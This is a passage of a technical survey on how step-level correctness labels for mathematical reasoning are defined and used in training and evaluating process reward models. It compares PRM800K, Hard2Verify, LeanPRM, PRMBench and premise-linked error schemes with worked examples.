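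Their other reason is the effort of labelling. A program can check the final answer to most MATH problems, but the team expected this not to hold in more complex domains. There, a person who judges a whole solution has to look for a mistake anyway, and finding the first one is enough to show that the solution is wrong. Labelling each step up to that mistake takes about the same effort.

The argument about labelling cost fits a two-label schema better than OpenAI's three-label one, which also requires labellers to decide whether each step before the mistake is positive or neutral. And a step can be labelled negative just because it is hard to check, so the first negative step isn't always the first mistake.

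Neither reason assumes that steps after a mistake are impossible to label. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) nonetheless cites *Let's Verify Step by Step*, along with ProcessBench, as a precedent for labelling only up to the first error, on the ground that the correctness of later steps is hard to define. That argument comes from ProcessBench. OpenAI's paper gives no reason to stop at the first error if a team isn't comparing two kinds of training and can afford more labels.

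### An annotated solution

OpenAI published the full record of one phase 2 solution as an example of the data format. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The correct answer is 40,000, but the model answered 320,000.

| Steps | Content | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the aim of finding the largest integer that divides both numbers | 0 |
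| 2 | Proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for common factors | 0 |
| 3 | 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 |
| 4–14 | Factors 20! and explains how to combine the two factorisations | none |
| 15–16 | Takes 2⁹ and 5⁴ as the common powers and multiplies them to get 320,000 | none |

Step 3 is wrong because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. The right factorisation of 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵. The labeller stopped there, and the other 13 steps of the solution have no rating.

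Only the last two of those 13 steps are affected by the error. Steps 4 to 14 don't use the wrong factorisation, and they correctly factorise 20! as 2¹⁸ × 3⁸ × 5⁴ × 7² × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19. DeepMind's rule would have labelled all 13 steps "incorrect". PRM800K avoids those misleading labels, but it also records nothing about the eleven good steps.

The record also contains ratings for four alternatives to the first mistaken step, the only point at which labellers rated alternatives in phase 2. One repeated the false factorisation and got −1. The other three, including a proposal to use a factor tree, got 0. In all, the labeller gave seven ratings, none of them positive, in about four and a half minutes.

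Step 2 could easily have been rated great instead of neutral. Factoring both numbers is the method that solves the problem, and the instructions allow a great rating for a step that sets a direction. The labeller may have thought the proposal too obvious to count as progress. The choice of rating makes no difference if a PRM's users count neutral as positive, but if they count it as negative, the solution has three bad steps instead of one.

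### Product, minimum and the neutral label

OpenAI's PRM gives each step a probability for each of the three labels. To rank whole solutions, its users have to make two choices. One is whether to count neutral as positive or negative. Suppose the PRM gives a planning step a 30% chance of being positive, 65% of being neutral and 5% of being negative. The step scores 0.95 if neutral counts as positive and 0.30 if it counts as negative.

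The other choice is whether to combine the step scores by multiplying them or by taking the minimum. The two methods can rank solutions differently. If solution A has five steps that each score 0.9, its product is 0.59 and its minimum is 0.9. If solution B has four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.7, its product is 0.67 and its minimum is 0.7. The product favours B because A's small doubts accumulate over five steps, while the minimum favours A because B has the lowest-scoring step.

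Lightman and colleagues tried all four combinations on 500 test problems. For each problem, they used the PRM to choose the best of up to 1,860 solutions, then checked that solution's final answer.

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The team called the differences minor but used the best combination, counting neutral as positive and taking the product, in the rest of its work. The highest and lowest figures differ by four problems out of 500. Counting neutral as positive helps with the product but hurts slightly with the minimum. The outcome reward model scored 72.4%, which is 29 problems fewer than the best PRM result. Both ways of combining scores remain in use. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, trains on true and false labels and ranks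 solutions by the minimum.

These results don't show that a third label is useless. All four figures come from one PRM trained on all three labels, and the experiment varied only how its output was interpreted. Testing whether collecting neutral labels helped would have required training a second PRM without them. The test also checks only the final answer, so a correct but padded solution counts as much as a concise one. And since the same generator wrote all the candidates, most of them probably contain similar planning lines. Counting those lines as bad would lower every score without changing the ranking much.

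The choice matters more for locating errors. Xia and colleagues trained the ReasonEval evaluators on PRM800K and kept its three classes. A step's validity score is the sum of its positive and neutral probabilities, and its redundancy score is the neutral probability alone. They compared the validity score with the positive probability alone on 159 solutions with correct final answers, 83 of which contained an incorrect step. They measured AUC, the percentage chance that an evaluator scores a random valid step above a random invalid one, which is 50 for guessing. Including the neutral probability raised the step-level AUC for all seven base models, from 89.6 to 92.8 for the largest, Llemma-34B, and from 73.5 to 85.7 for Mistral-7B.

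The two experiments are compatible. Low scores for padding matter little when a PRM is used to choose between whole solutions, because the solutions contain similar amounts of it. They matter more when the PRM is used to find an error, because steps are then compared with one another and a harmless restatement that scores 0.3 looks like a mistake.

### What later projects did with the third label

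Many projects merge neutral into positive. OpenAI did something similar when it used its large PRM to label data for smaller ones. It counted a step as incorrect if the large PRM assigned the negative label a probability above 20%, and as correct otherwise. Zheng and colleagues also merged neutral into positive when they trained a PRM on PRM800K as a baseline for ProcessBench.

That baseline is still in use. *SPRM* (2026) compares a new PRM with it and gives results by type of error. The baseline scores 62.2 on tests of soundness but 48.2 on tests of simplicity, which concern redundant and circular steps. Merging the labels may have contributed to this, because it teaches a PRM that a redundant step is as good as a useful one. But *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) reports a similar problem in standard PRMs generally, which often give good scores to steps that are valid but unnecessary.

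Other projects never collect a neutral label. Gadetsky and colleagues and *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* both define step labels as 0 or 1. The annotation tool Potato has a step-labelling mode based partly on PRM800K, but that mode makes the neutral rating optional, according to Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*. By default, the annotator clicks the first incorrect step and the tool marks every earlier step as correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents PRM training with three classes.

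The best evidence for keeping the label comes from ReasonEval's redundancy scores. On solutions from PRM800K's test set, half of which contained redundant steps, the evaluators' step-level AUC was between 67 and 72. This is well below their results for errors, a difference Xia and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity of redundancy. But a PRM trained on automatically generated binary labels scored only 53.0, compared with 70.9 for the evaluator with the same Mistral-7B base. Noise in the automatic labels could explain part of that gap.

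The scores also helped somewhat in selecting training data. Xia and colleagues removed solutions with high redundancy scores from a set of 10,000 training solutions, which left 71.9%. A model trained on the remainder solved 21.8% of MATH problems, compared with 20.3% for random selections of the same size and 22.2% for the full set.

OpenAI's criteria have also spread beyond mathematics. *VersaPRM* (2025), which builds synthetic training data for several subjects, uses the labels GOOD, OK and BAD with nearly the same definitions. A step that takes extensive effort to verify is still BAD, and a GOOD step can correct an earlier mistake.

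Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply three ratings to agents that use tools such as web search in *AgentProcessBench*, a benchmark of 8,509 labelled steps. They argue that an agent often can't know how its environment behaves without trying things, so it shouldn't be penalised for necessary exploration. If it opens a valid web address and gets a "page not found" error, the step is neutral. Unlike OpenAI's phase 2 labellers, their labellers keep rating steps after a mistake. Later steps that depend on the mistake get −1 until the agent explicitly corrects it or moves on to an independent subtask.

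Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.77. Language models recognised neutral steps less reliably than good or bad ones, and often rated them positive. Fan and colleagues think this is because the value of a neutral step may become clear only later, for example when the agent does or doesn't use a document it retrieved.

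## Labelling every step of a proof: Hard2Verify and LeanPRM

Zhao and colleagues could discard the steps after a first error because their classifier didn't need them. A benchmark that requires a verdict on every step must keep those steps, so its designers need a rule for labelling them. The table applies the three rules in use to OpenAI's published solution to the greatest-common-factor problem. Step 3 of the 16 steps is wrong, and only the last two build on it, though both are valid in themselves.

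| Rule | Which steps are incorrect | In this solution |
|---|---|---|
| Error carried forward | only steps that contain a mistake of their own | 1 (step 3) |
| Dependency rule | those steps, and any step derived from them | 3 (steps 3, 15 and 16) |
| All-later rule | the first mistaken step and everything after it | 14 (steps 3 to 16) |

A PRM trained on this solution would see one, three or fourteen examples of bad reasoning in the same text.

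### The case for each rule

School examiners often use error carried forward. If a pupil miscalculates the radius of a circle and then correctly works out the area from it, the pupil loses the mark for the radius but earns the marks for the area, so the teacher can see that the pupil knows how to find an area. Labelling training data this way also avoids teaching a PRM to distrust valid steps.

The rule also suits people who have to correct mistakes. In *BioPRM* (2026), a project on checking biological laboratory protocols, an early error doesn't automatically make the later steps wrong, so a scientist can use the labels to find which lines to change. The overall verdict can still be strict. In the project's main experiments, for example, a protocol counts as correct only if all of its steps do.

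The dependency rule shows readers which statements they can rely on. If a lemma is false, anything derived from it is unproved, however careful the derivation. A lemma that doesn't use it is unaffected, and someone repairing the proof can keep that part. But annotators have to work out which earlier steps each step uses, and error types become harder to assign. *AudioProcessBench*, which has a similar rule, needs an order of precedence for steps that rest on several earlier errors, because each step can have only one error type.

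The all-later rule, which DeepMind used in 2022, takes the least work to apply. It makes most sense when the steps form a single chain, as in many computer-checked proofs, where each command starts from the state that the previous command left. According to the prompt for LeanPRM's verifier, later steps are incorrect because each "depends on an invalid proof state". Informal solutions, like the one in the table, often aren't single chains.

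People often argue for strict grading by pointing to mathematics competitions, where a solution must be completely correct to earn full points. This supports a strict verdict on the whole solution, which all three rules can provide because each marks at least one step as incorrect whenever there is a mistake. It is a weaker argument for failing valid later steps, since Olympiad juries also give partial marks, sometimes for a useful lemma in a proof that fails elsewhere.

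### PRMBench's mixed labels

PRMBench is closest to error carried forward, although it doesn't follow the rule consistently. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built it by having GPT-4o insert errors of specified types into correct solutions from PRM800K. It contains 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and approved over 92% of the changes.

GPT-4o also listed the steps that were now wrong. It was instructed to list only steps it had changed, so a later step that it left alone should keep the label "correct" even if it rests on an error. PRMBench's averages fit this. A solution has 13.4 steps, and the first wrong one comes at about step 8. Under the all-later rule, a flawed solution would have six or seven incorrect steps, but the average is 2.1.

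The prompt gives no rule for a changed step whose only fault is that it uses an earlier error. In one published example, the solution needs a product of sines but uses the formula for a sum of sines. Steps 8 to 15 are all labelled "incorrect", even though steps 9 to 11 state and apply the formula correctly and step 14 correctly states that it doesn't help. Step 12 does make a new mistake by giving a wrong value for a sine. Under an error-carried-forward rule, at least four of these eight steps would have been labelled correct.

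This makes the benchmark's standard hard for a verifier to infer. Song and colleagues prompted the critics they tested to "evaluate each step independently", an instruction that fits error carried forward but not this example.

### Hard2Verify's annotation rules

*Hard2Verify* uses the dependency rule. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built it to test verifiers on the kind of proof that earned language models gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They collected 80 problems from recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve each one. In 78.5% of the samples the question is open-ended, so there is no short answer that a verifier could have memorised.

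The models set their own step boundaries, following a prompt that asked for an exam-style proof with a marker at the start and end of each step. The researchers then removed broken output and solutions that packed the argument into a few long, dense steps. This left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. These solutions kept the layout the models gave them, unlike those in ProcessBench.

The annotation took 52 people more than 500 hours. Of these annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The annotators accepted 1,080 steps (58%) and rejected 780. The published accuracy figures imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but completed only 4 of its 72 solutions without an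 error.

The annotators' instructions illustrate the dependency rule with an example. Step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Both steps are labelled incorrect, although the addition in step 2 is right. The 780 rejected steps therefore include both new mistakes and valid steps that build on earlier mistakes, and the labels don't distinguish between them.

A step must also justify what it uses. If it invokes a theorem, the annotator has to check that the theorem's conditions hold and that the step states and applies the consequence correctly. "Case 2 follows by a similar argument" is acceptable only if the argument also works for case 2. In one solution to a problem from the 2023 olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated an equality that held at one point as an identity between polynomials. The annotators rejected the step, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B, acting as a critic,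 accepted it.

Omissions needed a special rule because there is no text to mark. If the whole proof misses a case, the annotator marks its last step as incorrect. If the gap is in an intermediate result, the annotator marks the step that states the result and every step that depends on it. Suppose a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately, but covers only whole numbers in the positive case. The step that concludes the positive case is then incorrect. OpenAI's rule for incomplete answers is much the same.

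Hard2Verify's annotators recorded every error, "no matter how minor", so a small gap and a fatal flaw get the same label. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) separates them. Experts mark the first fatal error, which makes a proof invalid whatever comes later, and also list recoverable errors, which don't necessarily invalidate it. A proof must be free of both to count as fully correct. This distinction avoids treating everything after a minor error as worthless, but it requires a judgment about which errors are minor.

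### Three tasks on the same labels

Hard2Verify's labels support three tests of a verifier: judging every step, judging the whole solution, and identifying the first error. For the whole-solution test, Pandit and colleagues derive the verifier's verdict from its step labels, so a solution fails if the verifier marks any step as incorrect. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct items and on incorrect ones.

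| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 66.8 | 41.8 |

Whole solutions are the easiest to grade because a verifier can flag the wrong step and still reach the right verdict. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the flawed solutions when it labelled every step, but when the researchers asked it for the first error, it named the right step in only 62.7% of them. Because the verdict on a solution is derived from its step labels, a single false alarm is enough to reject a correct solution. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of correct steps but only 85.7% of correct solutions.

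The weaker verifiers mostly failed by approving almost everything. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 89.5% of the correct steps but caught only 22.1% of the incorrect ones. Different grading rules could explain part of this. The critics were prompted to reject any step based on an earlier error, but a PRM takes no such instruction, so it may have accepted valid steps that rest on a mistake. This can't explain most of the failure, because the same PRM located only 28% of the errors in the first-error task, where labels for later steps don't matter.

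ProcessBench asks a critic for the position of the first error. The other way to find it is to ask for a label on every step and take the first one marked "incorrect". Labelling every step raised GPT-5's balanced accuracy from 70.6 to 76.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 66.1. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because it makes a model inspect each step more closely.

When Pandit and colleagues asked for step labels, balanced accuracy rose for 19 of the 23 critics they compared. The harmonic mean of the same two accuracies, the score ProcessBench uses, rose for only 12 and fell for 11, with Seed-OSS-36B dropping from 45.2 to 33.6. The two measures can move in opposite directions because a critic that approves every step has a balanced accuracy of 50 but a harmonic mean of 0, and asking for step labels pushed some weaker critics towards approving everything. Pandit and colleagues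 therefore advise trying both prompts on each verifier. The form of the question can shift a result by more than ten points even when the human labels stay the same, which matters when comparing published scores.

### LeanPRM lets a proof checker do the labelling

Expert annotation takes 90 minutes per solution, which is too slow to produce much training data. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues replaced the annotators with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Their dataset, LeanPRM, has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps, or about 14 per proof. Verifiers trained on it read only ordinary mathematical prose.

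LeanPRM started with about 17,800 theorems that already had a formal statement. A Claude model then wrote a proof of each in numbered steps, pairing each step's prose with the line of Lean code that carried it out. This pairing also determines where each step begins and ends, because a step is whatever one Lean command does. The researchers wanted to keep the model's mistakes, so they never showed it Lean's response, which would have led it to repair them or give up. Unlike Song and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o for errors, they didn't ask the model to make any.

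Lean then checks the code. Steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the failing step and all later steps are labelled incorrect. A published example of this labelling uses the theorem that for any exponent k ≥ 2 and any bound N, some number n > N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors.

| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes an arbitrary bound N | correct |
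| 2 | Proposes n = 1 | correct |
| 3 | Splits the task into showing n > N and showing the divisibility | correct |
| 4 | Tries to show that 1 is greater than N | incorrect |
| 5 | Notes that for n = 1 the sum is 1, and that 1 divides 1 | incorrect |

Step 5 is true and doesn't use step 4, so an annotator following the dependency rule could accept it. The position of the first error is debatable too. Lean accepts step 2 because proposing a number is a legal move, but the model can't reach a correct proof without undoing it, so step 2 would be the first major mistake under DeepMind's 2022 definition.

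LeanPRM also has a rule that puts the error in an unfinished proof on its last step. In one case the model proves several facts about quadratic functions, writes "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i" as step 19, and stops. Step 19 is a harmless definition, but its label is "incorrect" because the proof never reaches its conclusion. The researchers tested four commercial models, and all of them accepted the step.

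### Failures that aren't mathematical

Lean can reject a line of code even when the mathematics is sound. One proof in the original pool uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The proof uses this fact correctly, but the code refers to it in a form that Lean's library doesn't accept. Because of that error, the all-later rule would label three good steps as incorrect.

After such a failure, a second model call reads Lean's error message and can fix a pure syntax error once, without changing the mathematics. If the repaired code passes, the proof stays in the dataset. Otherwise the model sorts the failure into one of ten classes, six for mathematical faults and four for problems with the formal code.

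To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge samples from the unfiltered pool without seeing them. It gave usable answers on 99 proofs. Of the 52 with a "correct" label, it disputed one. Of the 47 with an "incorrect" label, it found no error in 20. A second audit took 30 flagged steps from each of six classes:

| Reason for the failure | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|
| **Problems with the formal code** | |
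| Wrong direction in a rewrite | 28 of 30 |
| Theorem misapplied | 26 of 30 |
| Other | 26 of 30 |
| Misuse of automation | 23 of 30 |
| **Mathematical faults** | |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 |

The researchers therefore removed every proof whose first failure belonged to one of the four code classes, which accounted for 35.8% of the incorrect attempts. This filter was sensible, but much noise probably remains. In the two largest mathematical classes, which they kept, the judge still rated 43% of the flagged steps as sound. The researchers think most of these are correct steps that failed for formal reasons and that the second model misclassified. The all-later rule multiplies such errors, because a false alarm at step 5 of a 14-step proof produces ten wrong labels.

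The judge is a language model, so its verdicts can be wrong too. It could have missed subtle gaps that Lean detected. Human experts would have to read a sample of the disputed steps to find out which was right more often.

### When training and testing use different rules

To test the value of LeanPRM's labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K. They used the same training method and number of updates for both, and converted PRM800K's labels to LeanPRM's format.

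| Benchmark | What the score measures | Trained on LeanPRM | Trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | every label in a proof correct | 74.7 | 60.3 |
| Hard2Verify | verdict on the whole solution | 72.8 | 63.1 |
| IMO-GradingBench | verdict on the whole proof | 66.4 | 57.0 |
| PRMBench | first error | 47.4 | 43.3 |
| ProcessBench | first error | 74.9 | 83.0 |

LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 held-out proofs, comes from the same pipeline as LeanPRM's training data, so it favours the small LeanPRM-trained verifier. On this benchmark the small verifier is level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 75.3. On IMO-GradingBench, where humans graded the proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol is almost 17 points ahead. Some of the small verifier's success on LeanPRM-Bench may therefore come from having learned Lean's conventions, such as the rule for unfinished proofs.

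The verifier learns those conventions from its training reward. For a flawed proof, its step score is the share of correct steps it accepts times the share of incorrect steps it rejects. The step score makes up 70% of the reward, and the overall verdict makes up the other 30%. Suppose a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4, so seven steps are labelled incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 4 has found the error exactly, but its reward is 0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 = 0.4. It has to flag all seven to get the full reward of 1.

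The result on ProcessBench is harder to explain. ProcessBench scores only the first error, and both verifiers learned the all-later rule, so the treatment of later steps can't be the reason. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that LeanPRM and ProcessBench differ in what they count as a first error. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step without adequate justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only when it affects the validity of the solution. Their verifier should therefore flag an error too early when a step is true but poorly justified.

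The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly. Their evidence comes from a separate, longer training run, not from the verifier that scored 74.9. At three points in that run, they counted how often the model flagged a step before ProcessBench's reference step, and the count rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The rise fits their explanation, but noisy labels could also produce it. Between the first two counts, the model was training on the unfiltered pool, in which Lean had rejected many sound steps. The researchers also point out that PRM800K's solutions resemble ProcessBench's, which gives the other verifier an advantage. Reading the steps the model flagged early would show whether they lack justification.

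The other results are at least consistent with their view. The LeanPRM-trained verifier does better on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, where the task is to judge olympiad proofs and graders expect full justification. The all-later rule can't explain this gain, because these whole-solution verdicts don't depend on how the steps after an error are labelled. But the benchmarks also differ from ProcessBench in difficulty and solution style, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the standard of justification.

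PRMBench avoids a conflict by changing the score. Its default, PRMScore, combines two F1 scores, one for finding incorrect steps and one for recognising correct ones. Both are the usual F1, which balances false alarms against misses, not ProcessBench's version. In a 13-step solution where PRMBench marks only steps 8 and 9 as incorrect, a verifier that follows the all-later rule perfectly will flag steps 8 to 13, and four of those six flags count as false alarms. Its F1 is 0.50 for incorrect steps and 0.78 for correct ones. With equal weights, which match the published scores, the verifier gets 64 out of 100 even though it found the error exactly. The best models in Song and colleagues' own tests scored 68.8 overall.

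Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had told every model to label every step after the first error as incorrect, so PRMScore would have penalised the models for following instructions. They scored only the position of the first error instead. This removes the disagreement about later steps, but models and labels can still disagree about what counts as an error. In nearly a quarter of PRMBench's solutions, the inserted fault is redundancy or circular reasoning. A redundant step can be true, so a verifier that checks for incorrect mathematics is unlikely to flag it. This may partly explain why even Claude Fable 5.1 found the first error in only 48.6% of the solutions.

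## Separating new errors from inherited ones: premise-linked chains

Hard2Verify gives new mistakes and inherited errors the same label, but Mukherjee and colleagues separate them. They use "native error" for a mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation, and "accumulation error" for an inherited one. To tell these apart, a grader has to know which earlier steps each step uses, so they link every step to its premises and call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC).

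### From a chain to a graph

In an invented example, a garden measures 8 m by 5 m, fencing costs £3 a metre and turf costs £2 a square metre. The task is to find the total cost of fencing the garden and covering it with turf.

| Step | Content | Premises | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The perimeter is 2 × (8 + 5) = 26 m | question | correct |
| 2 | The area is 8 × 5 = 45 m² | question | native error |
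| 3 | The fence costs 26 × 3 = £78 | question, step 1 | correct |
| 4 | The turf costs 45 × 2 = £90 | question, step 2 | accumulation error |
| 5 | The total is 78 + 90 = £168 | steps 3 and 4 | accumulation error |

The links turn the chain into a graph with two branches, one for the fence and one for the turf, which meet at step 5. The error starts in the turf branch and reaches the total. Step 3 comes after the error but stays correct because it doesn't use the area.

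Formally, the premises P_i of a step s_i are a set of earlier steps, with the question counting as step 0. Let F(s | P) be 1 if someone can check step s knowing only P, and 0 otherwise. The premises must meet two conditions:

- **Verifiability:** F(s_i | P_i) = 1.
- **Minimality:** removing any step from P_i makes F equal 0.

A false step can still be checkable. Step 2 is wrong, but the question contains everything a reader needs to check it. Minimality excludes steps that matter only indirectly, so the area is not a premise of step 5, which just adds two costs. More than one set of premises can meet the conditions. If a solution states the same result twice, either statement could be the premise.

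A step is then correct if it contains no mistake of its own and all its premises are correct. It has a native error if it contains a mistake of its own, and an accumulation error if it is valid but at least one premise is not correct. Since a premise with an accumulation error isn't correct either, the accumulation error passes from step 4 to step 5.

Only valid steps can have accumulation errors, so a step that is wrong in itself has a native error even if it also rests on a wrong premise. *Graph of Verification* (2025), which describes another method of checking steps along a dependency graph, contains a good example. Someone starts in 1st place, falls back 5, moves ahead 2, falls behind 3 and jumps ahead 1. The solution gives the successive positions as 6th, 8th, 11th and 12th. Moving ahead 2 from 6th leads to 4th, so "8th" is a native error. "11th" follows correctly from 8th, so it is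 an accumulation error. "12th" is a second native error, since jumping ahead 1 from 11th leads to 10th. First-error annotation would record only "8th".

### How the labels are worked out

Mukherjee and colleagues first give a language model the question, the solution so far and the next step, and have it list all of that step's premises at once. They also tried asking about each pair of steps separately, which takes 45 queries for a ten-step solution. On correct GSM8K solutions, the pairwise method raised the share of premises that GPT-4o found from 94% to 99%, but lowered the share of its links that were right from 89% to 75%. The model often linked a step to indirect premises.

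Two checks then look for native errors. In the first, a model is given only the step and looks for a wrong calculation. In the second, it is also given the question and the step's premises, and the prompt tells it to assume the premises are correct and judge whether the step follows. Step 4 of the garden solution passes because 45 m² of turf would cost £90.

An ordinary program then follows the links and marks an accumulation error wherever a step passed both checks but has a premise that is not correct. This works only if the model has found the original mistake. If the model marks the area of 45 m² as correct, steps 4 and 5 are also marked correct.

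### The PERL dataset

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on PERL, a set of 607 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote 417 of the solutions, of which 203 reached the right answer and 214 did not. GPT-4o made the other 190 by inserting an error into a correct solution and adjusting the later steps to fit.

OpenAI's o1-preview model annotated the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5. In all, 2,134 steps are labeled correct, 764 have native errors and 741 have accumulation errors. Nearly half of the steps not labeled correct are therefore valid in themselves.

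The graphs are close to single chains. On average, a solution has 7.3 steps and its longest dependency path has length 6.0. For many of these solutions, the all-later rule would mark almost the same steps wrong. The links help here mostly by separating new errors from inherited ones, rather than by keeping unrelated steps from being marked wrong.

The annotation prompt doesn't clearly distinguish native errors from accumulation errors. Under its definitions, a step that uses "a wrong value of a variable" has a logical inconsistency, which is a native error, but a step that uses a wrong intermediate result has an accumulation error. The 45 in step 4 fits both descriptions. The first was presumably meant for steps that misquote an earlier value, but the prompt doesn't state this.

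Omissions and approaches that can't lead to a solution get a label for the whole chain. The last step of an unfinished solution therefore doesn't count as an error, whereas in LeanPRM it does.

### How much the links help

The larger models found most of the premises. GPT-4o found 94% of them on GSM8K and 90% on MATH, and Llama 3.1 70B found 98% and 97%. On MATH, however, only about 70% of the links each model proposed were correct.

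The next table compares two ways of labelling a step. In one, the model sees the whole chain up to that step. In the other, it first identifies the premises and then follows the procedure above. The figures are the average percentage of steps labelled correctly.

| Model | GSM8K, whole chain | GSM8K, premises | MATH, whole chain | MATH, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |
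| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

Only the smallest model in the table got worse, and only on MATH. Accuracy rose most on accumulation errors, which models rarely recognised when given the whole chain. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on these errors rose from 12.0% to 57.5%, and GPT-4o's from 13.2% to 44.9%. Accuracy on native errors rose less, from 60.9% to 75.3% for Llama and from 48.2% to 55.1% for GPT-4o.

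Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing irrelevant context, but the two setups also differ in other ways. When the model sees the whole chain, it has to choose among all the labels in one query and is prompted to mark a step correct unless it finds a specific error. When it is given only the premises, it makes two narrower checks, and the program assigns the accumulation errors. That program probably explains much of the jump from 12.0% to 57.5%. Running the same checks and program with the whole chain as context would show how much hiding the other steps contributes.

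The procedure also raises more false alarms. In MATH solutions with correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 96.2% of the steps correctly when given the whole chain but 77.9% when given the premises. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 98.6% to 91.8%. One false alarm can cause others, because every step that depends on the wrongly flagged step then looks like an accumulation error.

Inserted errors were easier to find than natural ones. Given the whole chain, GPT-4o labelled 75.3% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with an inserted error, but 53.8% in those where Llama had made the error itself. Scores on PRMBench, which consists of inserted errors, may therefore overstate a verifier's ability to find natural errors.

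### Wrong links and missing premises

Mukherjee and colleagues care more about missing premises than extra ones, because a reader can still check a step that lists an unnecessary premise. But an extra link can do harm when the program passes errors from premises to later steps. If the model had linked the cost of the fence to the area, step 3 would have been labeled an accumulation error. Extra links to indirect premises are harmless, since the error would have reached the step anyway. This may be why replacing the models' own links with o1-preview's made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by one point on GSM8K and rose by at most 3.5 points elsewhere.

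A missing link can change how an error is classified. If step 4 isn't linked to step 2, its figure of 45 has no source, so the check should reject the step as unsupported and label it a native error.

Unstated premises are harder to deal with. PERL's annotation rules treat mathematical principles as part of the question, which works for school mathematics. But suppose a solution assumes that a triangle is right-angled without stating it, and uses this in two separate steps. Those steps have no premise step to link to, so the graph shows two native errors. If the solution had stated the assumption, the same mistake would count as one native error and two accumulation errors.

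One remedy is to write down the missing premises. In *VeriCoT* (2025), when a step neither follows from earlier statements nor contradicts them, a language model proposes premises from the source material or common sense, such as "a father is a parent". The method keeps premises consistent with what is already established, and a reader can inspect them.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that PARC can't handle reasoning that needs common sense or specialist knowledge. Its system applies PARC's premise-finding method to long traces cut into sentences, and adds a web search to check facts and a logic solver to check inferences. On 13 traces, the system caught 80% of the errors annotators had marked, but only 31% of its flags were right. A plain GPT-5 prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. The solver rejects even small leaps and unstated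 assumptions, so implicit premises probably account for many of the false alarms.

Chen and colleagues accept these false alarms because a person reviews the flags. Their display colours each step by its own verdict and outlines it in red if it depends on an error. A mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace and saw that the final answer had inherited a mistake. She followed the links back to a subtraction in which the model had not reduced a digit after borrowing from it.

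### Withholding the failed premises

PARC's logical check assumes that the premises are true. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead presents ARES, a method in which a step can use only claims that have already passed. Under ARES, step 4 fails because its turf cost of £90 depends on the claim that the area is 45 m², which did not pass.

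ARES goes through the chain many times. At each claim, a model estimates the probability that the claims kept so far support it, and ARES keeps the claim with that probability. The claim's score is its average estimate over all the runs. If the area of 45 m² has a 10% chance of being kept, step 4 has the premise it needs in about 10% of runs and scores about 0.1, and so does step 5. A doubtful premise thus lowers the scores of later steps without marking them as definitely wrong. You et al. describe PARC's treatment of inherited errors as brittle.

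The advantage depends on the test. On artificial proofs with a necessary rule removed, ARES with GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 90.3, averaged over sound and unsound steps, against 62.8 for a prompt that judged the whole chain at once. On PRMBench, they scored about the same, at 64.0 and 64.3 respectively. PRMBench mostly labels valid later steps as correct, so a verifier gains little by rejecting inherited errors. Unlike PARC's labels, a low ARES score doesn't distinguish native errors from inherited ones.

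### Grading premises and conclusions separately

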